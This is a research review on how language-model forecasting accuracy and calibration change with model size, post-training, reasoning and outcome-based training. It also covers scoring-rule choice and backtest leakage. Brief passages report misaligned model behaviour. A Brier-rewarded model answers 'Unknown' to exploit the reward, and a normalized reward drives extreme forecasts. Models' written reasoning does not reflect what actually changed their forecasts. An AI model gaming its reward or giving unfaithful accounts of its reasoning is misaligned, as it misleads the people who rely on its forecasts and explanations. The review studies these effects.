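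The more capable models may have forecast measles better most of the time but overshot enormously a few times. That would explain why their coverage and Brier scores were better while their average CRPS was worse. This isn't proven, because the coverage figures are averages over all models and don't show which models overshot or how often. Comparing the models' median CRPS, which a few extreme forecasts can't distort, would test it directly.

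If this is right, how much the measles result matters depends on how the forecasts are used. A health agency that fed every forecast straight into its hospital planning could make terrible decisions because of one absurd number. An analyst who read the forecasts first would throw out a prediction of 4 billion cases in one state, or cap it at the state's population. The models couldn't apply such a cap in the main test because they saw only unlabeled numbers.

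It would also help to know how much of the capable models' loss is calibration error, which is easier to correct than poor discrimination. *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* shows how to split the average CRPS into the same three parts as the Brier score.

### How the choice of score shapes a scaling trend

Merrill and colleagues compare their finding with an earlier warning about scores. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) examine "emergent" abilities, which small models seem to lack and larger ones seem to acquire suddenly, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They argue that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers.

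Suppose a model has to write a five-digit number and gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. It gets the whole number right with probability p⁵. As p rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, the share of fully correct answers rises from 3% to 17% to 59%. The model improves steadily at single digits, but its score for fully correct answers stays low at first and then rises sharply.

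Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern in the arithmetic of OpenAI's GPT-3 models. When they counted wrong digits instead of perfect answers, the same outputs showed smooth improvement. They also looked at multiple-choice tasks on which Google's LaMDA models seemed to improve suddenly. The score for these tasks gave a model full credit if it assigned the highest probability to the correct option, and none otherwise. The jumps disappeared when they used the Brier score instead.

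Other researchers dispute how much this explains. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models during training and found that both accuracy and Brier score on two exam benchmarks began to improve only once the models' text-prediction error had fallen below a certain level. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, objects that the measure Schaeffer and colleagues used to detect jumps can miss obvious ones, such as the jump in scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% from four models of increasing size. Schaeffer and colleagues themselves say that some emergent abilities may be real.

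This dispute is about whether models improve suddenly or gradually, while Merrill and colleagues' result is about whether they get better or worse. In the five-digit example, p⁵ rises whenever p does, so both scores rank the models in the same order and would give the same Spearman correlation. The choice of score changes the shape of the trend but not its direction. A Brier score at one threshold and CRPS can rank models in opposite orders because they depend on different parts of the forecast.

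Neither of the scores Merrill and colleagues use distorts the result the way counting only perfect answers does, although they call their reversal a more concerning version of the same problem. Someone who needs to know whether cases will pass 150 should choose a model by its Brier score on questions like that, but the whole distribution matters for deciding how many hospital beds to prepare.

### Where yes/no questions could show the same weakness

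Inverse scaling, where more capable models score worse, could appear on yes/no questions with thresholds far above the usual outcomes. Suppose a weaker model, A, gives an event probability p and a more capable model, B, gives it a higher probability q. B has the worse average Brier score if the event happens less often than (p + q)/2. For example, if A gives a 0% chance of an outbreak exceeding 5,000 cases and B gives 30%, B scores worse if such outbreaks happen less than 15% of the time.

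Few questions in common benchmarks would test this. ForecastBench's generated questions often use the current value as the threshold, like the one about the temperature in Abbeville. Some of the game's questions do too, such as whether a civilization's treasury will exceed its level at turn 60. A question about whether measles cases will pass ten times the previous record would be a better test.

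The losses on such questions would often be small. If the threshold is above a model's 90th percentile, the model gives the event at most a 10% chance, so its loss is at most 0.01 when the event doesn't happen. A rank correlation could still be strongly negative, because it doesn't measure the size of the differences. For larger losses, the model's 75th percentile, or even its median, would have to be above the threshold.

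A model may also answer differently when asked about the threshold directly. If its 90th percentile is 10,000 cases, it should give a 10% chance of more than 10,000, but a direct question might lead it to treat that number as implausible and give a lower probability. Yes/no forecasts calculated from quantiles can't show whether this happens.

Merrill and colleagues recommend testing Brier scores at high thresholds, and they could do so with the measles forecasts they already have. A threshold above the largest outcome in the data would be too high, because every answer would be No and the model with the lowest probabilities would score best, even if its forecasts contained no information about measles. At the 99th percentile of outcomes, about 13 of the 1,339 state-seasons would still resolve Yes, so a model could improve its score by giving high probabilities to those state-seasons.

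## What could make a large model confidently wrong?

Overconfidence is common in yes/no forecasts. Researchers have proposed several reasons why a large model might be confidently wrong, but there is little evidence that overconfidence grows with model size. Most experiments that compared sizes used numerical forecasts, exam questions or puzzles, and most studies of yes/no forecasts compared a handful of models without isolating the effect of size.

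### Following a trend too far

Merrill and colleagues blame trend-following for capable models' bad forecasts of fast growth, and it could also produce a confidently wrong yes/no forecast. In the simulated epidemic described earlier, there were 41 new infections on the last day of data. Suppose the question is whether there will be more than 41 on some later day. A model that extends the growth forecasts 95%, and a model that misses it forecasts 50%. Ninety days later there are about 250 new infections, so the trend-following model scores 0.0025 and the other scores 0.25. At 210 days there are only about 13, and the trend-following model scores 0.9025. It would have to be right on more than 72.5% of such questions to get a better average score than the other model.

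This didn't happen in the strategy game, where more capable models did better on yes/no questions at every horizon, even though some questions asked whether a quantity would exceed its level at turn 60. One likely reason is that a quantity can collapse and still end up above that level. If a treasury grows from 261 gold to 1,000 and then drops to 500, it has lost half its value, but the answer is still Yes. The game results also compare models by capability, not size.

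### What post-training adds

Merrill and colleagues tested the effects of both size and post-training in Llama 3.1. They used the versions with 70 and 405 billion parameters, each as a base model, trained only to predict text, and as an instruct model, which has also had post-training. All four models forecast the same 100 simulated epidemics and 100 series with linear growth. Each model received 60 days of data as plain numbers and continued each series ten times, and the ten continuations together formed its forecast.

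These are the median CRPS values for the epidemics, in new infections per day:

| Model | 16 days ahead | 90 days ahead | 210 days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B base | 1,300 | 270 | 190 |
| 70B instruct | 1,000 | 310 | 230 |
| 405B base | 1,500 | 550 | 680 |
| 405B instruct | 1,500 | 9,400 | 23,000 |

The four models are about equally good at 16 days. At 210 days, size and post-training each worsened the forecasts, and post-training worsened the larger model's much more. The 405B base model's median error was more than three times the 70B base model's, and post-training multiplied it by about 34. Post-training barely changed the 70B model's median error, but it made the error at least ten times as large in 41% of the epidemics, compared with 63% for the 405B model.

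Even excluding the most extreme results, the 405B instruct model's average error was 3.6 × 10¹⁶ new infections a day, in populations of at most one million. Anyone would reject a forecast that far off. The median error of 23,000 is more worrying, because an epidemic in a population that size could produce that many infections in a day.

On the linear series, post-training made the 70B model's errors about 20% larger at 210 days and left the 405B model's unchanged. It did not make errors ten times larger on any linear series at that horizon. Unlike the linear series in the main study, these had no sudden drop. They differ from the epidemics both in how they grow and in whether the growth breaks, so this comparison alone can't show which difference matters.

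This is the study's best evidence about parameter count, but it doesn't show that the larger model would do worse on yes/no questions. Merrill and colleagues could check that with the continuations they already have. For example, if seven of the ten exceed a threshold, the implied probability is 70%. The instruct models also had to continue bare numbers without their usual chat format, which may have made their forecasts worse. And because Meta doesn't release the intermediate versions, nobody outside the company can tell which part of post-training worsened the forecasts.

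Post-training also harms calibration on factual questions, but there the harm is smaller in larger models. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared base and instruct models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. They used expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right. ECE doesn't square the gap, so these figures aren't comparable with the calibration errors in earlier sections:

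| Family | Smaller model, base → instruct | Larger model, base → instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B) | 0.066 → 0.167 | 0.057 → 0.109 |
| Qwen3 (4B and 30B) | 0.043 → 0.242 | 0.040 → 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 (4B and 27B) | 0.062 → 0.421 | 0.103 → 0.245 |

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues calculated these confidences from the probabilities the models assigned to each answer. When they asked the instruct models to state a percentage instead, as forecasting studies usually do, calibration was much worse. The larger model was still better calibrated in the Llama and Gemma families, but slightly worse in Qwen3 (0.676, against 0.654 for the smaller model).

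The only comparison so far of yes/no forecasts before and after post-training suggests that the training helps. In FOReCAst, OLMo 7B scored much better after training to follow instructions, but that benchmark's score is doubtful and the comparison covers only one model size.

### Confidence that stays high at every size

A larger model may be right more often than a small one without being any more cautious. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) found that every model's median stated confidence was between 80% and 100% on two question-answering benchmarks, and that it stayed almost the same as model size increased. Calibration improved because accuracy rose towards the stated confidence. If a model always states 90%, raising its accuracy from 60% to 80% lowers the calibration part of its Brier score from 0.09 to 0.01.

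Large models look well calibrated on exams but not on forecasts, possibly because a larger model can learn more exam answers but not the outcomes of events that haven't happened. If its accuracy on forecasts rises only a little with size and its confidence stays at 90%, it will remain badly overconfident. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation on yes/no forecasts with models of different sizes.

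On questions with known answers, calibration mostly improves with size. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) found this for factual knowledge in most model families, and *BAS* (2026) found that larger models generally gave more reliable confidence estimates, although individual models varied a lot.

Larger models are not always better calibrated. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025), models judged how confident climate experts were in various statements, and the 70B version of Llama 3 overstated that confidence much more than the 8B version. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) tested models on questions about medical images. The larger model was better calibrated in 8 of 15 comparisons with a smaller model from the same family and worse in 7, about what one would expect if size made no difference.

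Here too, the result depends on the measure. In *Models in the Same Family are NOT Trust-Equivalent* (2025), smaller models had better ECE but worse Brier scores than larger ones on a language-inference task. ECE measures the gap between confidence and accuracy, which can be smaller for a less accurate model, as it is for the small model in the 60%/70% example.

Task difficulty may also matter more than model size. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models didn't adjust their confidence enough when a task became easier or harder. On an easy version of one task, their stated confidence averaged 80.5%, but they were right 92% of the time. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) describes an earlier finding that larger models were underconfident on easy tasks and overconfident on hard ones, while smaller models were overconfident on both. If so, good calibration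 on easy questions doesn't show how well a large model will do on hard forecasts.

### Knowledge that doesn't reach the forecast

A model can state the right facts when asked and still ignore them in its forecast. Merrill and colleagues asked four models what was happening to the economy in each of the study's 12 hyperinflation episodes. The models described an inflation crisis in 46 of 48 answers. The other two answers, both about Indonesia in 1993–97, described the boom before the crisis, which is hardly a mistake because the currency only collapsed in late 1997.

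Telling the models what the numbers represented did not weaken the inverse scaling on hyperinflation. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 forecast Brazilian prices from data for 1985–89. It wrote that currency reform could stabilize prices but still followed the trend, and its median forecasts were about seven million times too high.

The same kind of information helped a great deal with other data. Naming the country and start date of a COVID-19 series in the prompt raised the correlation between capability and accuracy from −0.49 to +0.39. Naming the data also raised the correlation for house prices by 0.86, enough to make it positive, and made it less negative for measles and the simulated epidemics. For measles, telling the models in one sentence that the data described a communicable disease changed the correlation from −0.50 to −0.08 at 20 weeks, but only from −0.49 to −0.39 at 12 weeks.

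A general warning was less useful. When Merrill and colleagues told the models that the current trend "may or may not continue", the inversion weakened for house prices, from −0.67 to −0.26, but not clearly for COVID-19 or hyperinflation.

The hyperinflation probe is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model can know that a country had hyperinflation without knowing when its prices would stabilize. The weakest of the four models, GPT-3.5 Turbo, also correctly identified all 12 crises, so a difference in this knowledge can't explain why more capable models forecast worse. The COVID-19 result is ambiguous because naming the country and date may have helped capable models reason about epidemics or recall the actual case numbers.

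Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, looked for knowledge inside models that their forecasts don't use. They trained probes, small predictors that take a model's internal activations as input, on an 8B model specialized in forecasting and on two general-purpose models. For all three, the probes' forecasts were much better calibrated than the model's own. They also found that removing an influential source from the prompt often changed a forecast without changing the model's written reasoning, so that reasoning is an unreliable guide to why a model was confident.

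Some of the probes' advantage may be ordinary recalibration. Training a probe requires questions with known answers, and someone with those answers could adjust the model's stated probabilities directly. The study also doesn't test whether larger models leave more of their knowledge unused, and Merrill and colleagues' prompt experiments used only numerical forecasts.

### Does more reasoning cause overconfidence?

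Reasoning probably isn't what makes capable models worse at numerical forecasts. In the strategy game, Merrill and colleagues found a correlation of −0.79 between capability and accuracy at the longest horizon among six models that could reason but had it switched off. The correlation was −0.56 among the 11 models that reasoned by default and −0.42 among all 28, which might suggest that reasoning makes the problem worse. However, neither smaller group's correlation is statistically significant, and a correlation within a group of reasoning models can't show what would happen if one of them reasoned less.

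A better test is to run the same model with and without extended reasoning, as Merrill and colleagues did with three capable models on 300 measles series. At 16 weeks, extended reasoning changed the models' average CRPS by between −22 and +4 cases, on scores of 520 to 628. It helped GPT-5.1 more at 8 and 12 weeks, reducing its error by about 44 cases. So reasoning neither caused nor fixed the poor long-range forecasts.

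The most prominent claim that reasoning harms calibration on yes/no questions comes from *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025). Nel tested five models on KalshiBench, a set of 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi that resolved in October and November 2025. Nel had each model reason, answer Yes or No, and then state its confidence from 0 to 100 that the answer was Yes. GPT-5.2, at a very high reasoning setting, had by far the worst Brier score, and only Claude Opus 4.5 beat the base-rate forecast, which scored 0.24.

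But most of the stated confidences don't match the answers. The reliability data in the paper make it possible to calculate how often each model would have been right if a number above 50 counted as Yes and a number below 50 as No:

| Model | Accuracy of its answers | Accuracy of its stated probabilities | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69% | 66% | 0.227 |
| Kimi K2 | 67% | 51% | 0.347 |
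| Qwen3-235B | 66% | 52% | 0.346 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65% | 41% | 0.433 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64% | 46% | 0.339 |

Most likely, the models often reported their confidence in their own answer instead of the probability of Yes. A model that gives No a 95% chance should write 5, but it may write 95. GPT-5.2 gave a number above 50 on 299 of the 300 questions, although only 40% resolved Yes and its own answers must often have been No.

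If all of GPT-5.2's numbers were its confidence in its own answers, its Brier score would be about 0.25 instead of 0.433, based on the averages in the paper. It would still be overconfident, with average confidence of 80% and accuracy of 65%, but only slightly worse than the base-rate forecast. The poor scores of Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek may have the same cause.

In KalshiBench, each model had to answer before giving its confidence, which may have added to the overconfidence. On MMLU, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that instruct models' stated confidence was on average 18 percentage points higher when an answer appeared as their own than when the same answer appeared to come from the user.

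Even with correct scores, KalshiBench couldn't show that reasoning or size causes overconfidence, because Nel didn't test any model at two reasoning settings or compare two sizes from one family. Metaculus compared reasoning settings, and high reasoning seemed to help slightly. However, its tournament mixes yes/no questions with other types.

Longer reasoning may still hurt performance on some tasks. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* reports that models in the climate study became more overconfident and much less accurate when they had more room to reason. But that study asked models to judge how confident experts are in a statement, which is quite different from forecasting an event.

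### A shared lean towards Yes

Models can also do badly because they lean towards one answer. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave 568 yes/no questions from Metaculus to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Their average probabilities were 12, 7 and 14 percentage points higher, respectively, than the share of questions that resolved Yes.

A lean increases the Brier score by at least the square of its size, which is about 0.014 for GPT-4o, 0.005 for Claude and 0.020 for Gemini. Gemini's increase is nearly as large as the 0.024 by which Qwen2.5's score improved when it went from 7 to 32 billion parameters. A difference in lean could easily make a larger model score worse than a smaller one, but Spiro didn't compare sizes.

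Spiro also found that the three models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and concludes that they act almost like a single forecaster. This figure is much less informative than it seems, because an error here is the forecast minus the outcome, and all three models face the same outcome. Suppose two forecasters independently pick a random number between 0 and 1 for every question, and half of the questions resolve Yes. The outcome adds a variance of 1/4 to both errors, and each forecaster's random numbers add 1/12. The correlation is therefore

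(1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12) = 0.75.

The models may well make the same mistakes, but a correlation of 0.77 isn't enough to show it. The shared lean towards Yes is better evidence.

Some models lean towards Yes, but in FOReCAst, Qwen2.5 7B apparently answered No to almost every question. Either lean can raise or lower a model's score, depending on how many questions resolve Yes, so it could make a larger model look worse on one set of questions and better on another.

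### Older cases of inverse scaling

The Inverse Scaling Prize was a contest for tasks on which larger models do worse, where "larger" meant trained with more compute. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, describe the 11 winners from 99 submissions and propose four causes:

| Proposed cause | Example task | What larger models tended to do |
|---|---|---|
| Strong memory of training text | End a famous quote with a different word | Give the usual ending |
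| Imitation of human mistakes | Judge a logical argument that people often get wrong | Make the same mistake |
| An easier task that resembles the real one | Answer a question containing "not" | Ignore the "not" |
| Misleading examples in the prompt | Judge whether a bet was a good decision | Judge it by its result |

The betting task, called hindsight neglect, is the closest to forecasting because it requires a yes/no judgment about probabilities. In one question, David can play a game with a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of earning $5. He plays and earns $5. The model has to say whether he made the right decision. The expected value is

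0.94 × (−$50) + 0.06 × $5 = −$46.70,

so the correct answer is No.

Before this question, the prompt gives ten solved examples. In one, Michael takes a bet with a 91% chance of losing $900 and loses, and the answer is No. In another, David takes a bet with a 70% chance of earning $250 and wins, and the answer is Yes. Every example fits two rules, "answer Yes if the expected value was positive" and "answer Yes if the player made money". Small models used neither rule and guessed, with about 50% accuracy. Larger models picked up the rule about making money and got the final question wrong more often than chance, because the test uses only bets that lost money despite a positive expected value or made money despite a negative one.

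*Emergent Inabilities?* (Michaelov and Bergen, 2023) confirmed that accuracy on hindsight neglect fell as parameter count rose in the eight Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters and were trained on the same text. Accuracy also fell during training, and faster in the larger models. The comparison isolates parameter count well, but the task isn't a forecast, because the prompt includes the bet's outcome.

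Similar mistakes could affect real forecasts. If a prompt includes ten past questions that all happened to resolve Yes, a more capable model might be quicker to infer that the next one will too. A model with a stronger memory of its training data might also give too little weight to recent news that contradicts that data. Both explanations are plausible, but they need testing on forecasts.

Some of the trends later reversed. Jason Wei and colleagues tested Google's PaLM models, which have up to 540 billion parameters, and found that performance on 7 of the 11 tasks fell and then improved as the models grew, a pattern called U-shaped scaling. On hindsight neglect, accuracy fell across three sizes of GPT-3 and again with GPT-3.5, but GPT-4 got every question right. A capable enough model can apparently infer the intended rule from the examples.

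Larger models don't always recover, though. McKenzie and colleagues note that on three of the seven tasks, the larger PaLM models still did worse than the small ones, and GPT-4 still did badly at changing the endings of famous quotes. On another task, models had to repeat or capitalize a sentence without obeying instructions hidden inside it. Performance first improved with training compute and then got worse. So a trend among small models, whether upward or downward, doesn't show what larger ones will do.

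Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, found that larger models did worse on some ordinary benchmark questions and attributed this to their long answers. Hakim tested 31 models on 1,485 questions, and models with up to 10 billion parameters beat those with more than 70 billion on 115 of the questions. When Hakim asked seven models to answer these 115 questions briefly, the large models' accuracy rose by 26 percentage points, and the gap between them and the small models shrank from 44 points to 15.

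Some of the improvement from brevity may come from how Hakim chose the questions, which were ones that large models had failed. Suppose two models each answer 80% of questions correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. Model A will be right and model B wrong on 16% of the questions. If we keep only those questions, A scores 100% and B scores 0%. If we then change the prompt enough to produce fresh answers, both should score about 80% again, and the change will seem to have improved B's accuracy. Testing another change of wording that doesn't ask for brevity would show how much of the improvement comes from this selection.

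Brevity also didn't help on BoolQ, the study's only benchmark of yes/no questions. The large models' deficit there rose from 23.5 to 24.3 points. BoolQ tests reading comprehension, and Hakim scored only whether answers were right, so the study doesn't show whether long answers make large models overconfident about future events.

### Evidence from yes/no forecasts

Overconfidence and a lean towards one answer have the best support from yes/no forecasts. KalshiBench shows overconfidence even if GPT-5.2 misreported its probabilities, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* shows a lean in all three models it tested. Results from the two Llama 3.1 models that predicted the outcomes of online debates suggest that a larger model can be more overconfident and lean further towards one answer.

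That pair may not be typical. In both of FutureSearch's pairs, the larger model was about as well calibrated as the smaller one and had the better Brier score.

The game's yes/no results point against the trend-following explanation. Yes/no forecasts from models of different sizes give little or no support to the other explanations. The Llama 3.1 experiment would be the easiest to extend. Researchers could ask the same four models whether infections will exceed various levels in the same 100 epidemics, and compare their Brier scores.

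## Can a small model trained to forecast beat a larger one?

A small model trained to forecast can beat a larger one, at least when the larger one hasn't had the same training. Several teams have trained models with 8 to 120 billion parameters on forecasting questions, and these have matched or beaten general-purpose models that are larger or probably larger. This isn't inverse scaling, because the models differ in training as well as size.

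Much of the evidence comes from two companies that sell forecasting, Lightning Rod Labs and Mantic, and both have an interest in the result.

### How outcome-based training works

In outcome-based training, a model forecasts events whose outcomes the trainers already know, and it becomes more likely to reason in the ways that led to good scores. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) describes how Lightning Rod Labs trained its model Foresight-32B this way.

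To collect questions with known answers, the researchers had software write 5,120 yes/no questions from news articles and another language model check later news for the outcomes. They then hid everything published after the forecast date. This step matters. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) found that over 40% of the questions their software selected contained the answer, and that a model trained on the uncorrected questions got worse at forecasting.

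The model then made four forecasts for each question, each with its own written reasoning. The researchers scored each forecast against the outcome and subtracted the average of the four scores. Finally, they updated the model to make the reasoning behind above-average forecasts more likely and the reasoning behind the others less likely.

Suppose the four forecasts are 30%, 50%, 60% and 80%, and the event happens. Their Brier scores are 0.49, 0.25, 0.16 and 0.04, with an average of 0.235. The 80% forecast did 0.195 better than average, so the update favors it most. (Foresight-32B's reward was actually the logarithmic score, but the procedure is the same.)

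On a single question, the wrong forecast can earn the highest reward. Levy (2026) points out in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* that the best forecast for rolling a six is 1/6, but a forecast of 100% earns the highest reward when a six comes up. This kind of luck averages out only over many questions.

### Why the reward can't just be for picking the right side

Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening. The table compares a reward of 1 for being on the right side of 50% with the Brier score:

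| Forecast | Average reward for the right side | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.70 | 0.233 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.210 |
| 99% | 0.70 | 0.294 |

The Brier score is best at 70%, but the right-side reward is the same for all three forecasts, so it does not discourage a forecast of 99%. In practice it also pushes forecasts away from 50%, because a model's answers vary between attempts. Some answers scattered around 55% will fall below 50%, where they usually miss the reward, but answers scattered around 95% rarely fall that low.

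Chandak and colleagues saw the effect on open-ended questions, where the model names an answer and gives a probability that it is correct. After training with a reward for accuracy alone, the model scored worse than it would have by always giving its answer a probability of zero. When the reward was the Brier score alone, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time, because a correct guess made with low confidence earned so little reward. Rewarding both accuracy and the Brier score reduced this to about 4%. For yes/no questions, they used the Brier score alone.

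Even a Brier reward can produce extreme forecasts if the training algorithm rescales it. Lightning Rod Labs encountered this problem in an earlier study with two academics, *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025). The study used Group Relative Policy Optimization, a common algorithm that divides the rewards for each question by their standard deviation.

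For the event with a 70% chance, a forecast of 90% scores 0.08 better than a forecast of 70% if the event happens and 0.32 worse if it doesn't, so the 70% forecast is better by 0.04 on average. But with only two forecasts, dividing by the standard deviation gives the better-scoring one +1 and the other −1, however large the difference between their scores. The 90% forecast gets the +1 70% of the time, so training pushes the model towards 90%.

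With the division, 39.3% of the trained model's forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the probability scale, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Without it, only 7.9% were in those two tenths. Foresight-32B, Mantic's model and Chandak and colleagues' model were all trained without the division.

### Small trained models against large untrained ones

These are the Brier scores from Lightning Rod Labs' two papers:

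| Trained model | Test questions | Before training | After training | Larger untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foresight-32B | 293 from Metaculus | 0.247 | 0.179 | Qwen3-235B: 0.211 |
| Foresight-32B | 500 machine-written | 0.243 | 0.198 | Qwen3-235B: 0.226 |
| 14B model, seven forecasts combined | 1,265 from Polymarket | 0.215 | 0.190 | OpenAI's o1: 0.202 |

Foresight-32B provides the clearest comparison because it started as Qwen3-32B, and the larger 235B model is also a Qwen3 model. On the Metaculus questions, forecasting training improved the score by 0.068, nearly twice the 0.036 gained by switching to the 235B model without that training. Training helped more on these questions than on the machine-written ones, so the model probably didn't just learn patterns specific to the software that wrote its training questions.

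The 14B model's win over o1 is less convincing. The 14B model combined seven forecasts per question, while o1 seems to have made one. A version of the 14B model trained on less data and making one forecast per question scored 0.199, almost the same as o1. OpenAI doesn't publish o1's size, but Turtel and colleagues guess that it is 10 to 100 times larger than the 14B model. Polymarket's prices scored 0.151, much better than any of the models.

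The academic evidence is more mixed. Chandak and colleagues trained OpenForecaster-8B mainly on open-ended questions, and on questions of that type it had a better Brier score than gpt-oss-120b, which did not get this training. On 449 yes/no questions from Metaculus, it beat DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Maverick but did significantly worse than gpt-oss-120b. One likely reason is that only 2,000 of its roughly 54,000 training questions were yes/no. In a separate experiment, training on open-ended questions alone did not improve yes/no forecasts.

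Mantic trained gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 yes/no questions, with a reward based on the Brier score. Thinking Machines, whose training service Mantic used, published the results in *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*. The test used Metaculus's baseline score, 100 × (1 + log₂ p), where p is the probability the model gave to what actually happened. A forecast of 50% scores 0 and a perfect forecast scores 100. Training raised the model's average score from 38.6 to 45.8, about the same as always giving the actual outcome 69% instead of 65%. The model scored below all the leading general models in the test before training, and slightly above the best of them, Gemini 3 Pro, afterward.

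Mantic's software for researching questions and building forecasts contributed at least as much to the score as training did. Without the software, training added only 3 points, and the trained model never reached the 38.6 that the untrained model scored with the software.

The largest lead of a small trained model over a general model comes from a task only loosely related to forecasting events. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, asked models which of two research ideas had scored better on a benchmark. An answer counted only if the model picked the right idea in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. Training raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 20% to 77%, compared with 61% for GPT-5. But the training and test questions both came from language-processing research. On ideas from other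 fields, the trained model and GPT-5 both scored about 46%. The models also chose an idea instead of giving a probability, so these results don't show whether training reduced overconfidence.

### How much of the improvement is better calibration?

Much of Foresight-32B's lead over Qwen3-235B may come from better calibration, which the larger model could gain without any training. On the Metaculus questions, the expected calibration error (the average gap between the forecast probabilities and how often the events happened) was 0.10 for Foresight-32B and 0.19 for Qwen3-235B.

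Correcting the miscalibration completely would remove the calibration part of the Brier score, which is at least the square of the average calibration gap. For Qwen3-235B, that square is 0.19² ≈ 0.036, so its score would fall from 0.211 to 0.175 or lower, slightly better than Foresight-32B's uncorrected 0.179. The same correction would lower Foresight-32B's score to 0.168 or lower.

This estimate overstates how well both models would do, because the correction uses the test's own outcomes. A correction based on other questions would help less. Still, the useful comparison for anyone choosing between the two models is the small trained model against a recalibrated large one, and *Future-as-Label* doesn't include it. In their survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu et al. (2026) describe a separate calibration model that worked better than training specifically for forecasting.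 They call for a test that gives both methods the same data, model and computing budget.

Training may also teach a model how rarely the events in such questions happen. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, the trained models gave low probabilities much more often than the original model. If most questions resolve No, this alone can improve the score considerably.

*Future-as-Label* doesn't report a score for a base-rate forecast, so it's unclear how much Foresight-32B learned beyond the base rate. A base-rate forecast would beat Foresight-32B's score of 0.179 if fewer than about 23% of the Metaculus questions resolved Yes, which is quite possible. In Mantic's test, also on Metaculus questions from 2025, always answering 18.8% scored 22.3, which implies that about 23% resolved Yes.

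### Backtests and live questions

All the forecasting results above come from backtests, in which models forecast events that have already happened. A backtest can leak information about the outcomes, but if the leak is in the news articles, all models that receive the same articles should benefit.

Mantic's backtest may give the trained model an unfair advantage. The test questions come from the second quarter of 2025, but the training questions run from August 2024 to December 2025, so the model could have learned about later events in training. The general models in the comparison had cutoffs before the test began. Rewards for yes/no forecasts probably teach a model few new facts, so the advantage may be small, but training only on questions from before the test period would have avoided it.

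Lightning Rod Labs also tested Foresight-32B on live questions in *Foresight 32B Beats Frontier LLMs on Live Polymarket Predictions*. The models forecast 251 open Polymarket questions on July 25, 2025, and the company collected the outcomes a month later. This Foresight-32B was probably an earlier version, because only about 70% of its training data was synthetic. It scored 0.199, compared with 0.253 for the untrained Qwen3-32B and 0.170 for the market, and it beat o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus.

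This is better evidence than a backtest because nobody knew the outcomes when the models made their forecasts. But the seller ran the test and chose to publish it, and one set of questions from a single day can't show whether the lead would last. The general models also dated from mid-2025, and companies have since released much stronger ones.

### What happens when every size gets the same training?

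Levy's thesis comes closest to isolating the effect of model size in trained forecasters. Levy trained the 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameter versions of Qwen2.5 in the same way, twice each. All three sizes stopped improving at about the same score, and the differences between them were no larger than the noise between runs.

This could mean that training removes the advantage of size, but the test wasn't well suited to detecting that advantage. Each model received only a few paragraphs of news per question, and Levy suspects that this limited all of them. The larger model may have had too little evidence to do better. The training also covered just 512 questions.

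Levy rewarded and scored the models on how closely they matched the current Polymarket price, rather than on what actually happened, to avoid the noise of single outcomes. On that measure, even the trained 1.5B model beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Sonnet had not been trained to match prices. The news summaries came from an AI system with internet access, so some may have included the market's odds, which a small model could copy as easily as a large one.

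Chandak and colleagues also trained Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters), Llama 3.1 (8 billion) and Gemma 3 (4 billion) on their data. All three improved, but the two Llama models are different versions, so comparing them wouldn't isolate the effect of size.

Larger models may keep an advantage after training, since they usually start ahead, as the larger Qwen2.5 model did in the test by Li and colleagues. Mantic plans to train larger models with higher starting scores, such as Kimi K2.5. However, a model that starts further behind may have more to gain. Giving Qwen3-235B the same training as Foresight-32B would be a much better test than any of these, and Lightning Rod Labs has already published the training data.

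## Can the test itself create or hide an effect of size?

The test can create or hide an effect of size because the differences in score between larger and smaller models are small. When two models of one family both have Brier scores below 0.25, the larger one rarely beats the smaller by more than about 0.02. Seemingly minor choices in the test's design can change a score by that much.

### Leakage flatters models that remember more

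In a backtest, leakage favors models with later cutoffs, and it favors larger models if they remember more of what they read.

Even a faint memory of the outcome can improve a forecast's score a lot. Suppose a model with no memory of an event would give it a 40% chance, and the event happens. That forecast scores 0.36. If a vague memory moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the error score falls to 0.09, which is three quarters lower. In general, if leakage moves a forecast a share w of the way to the outcome, the score falls to (1 − w)² times its value without leakage (Zhang and Stadie, 2026, *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*).

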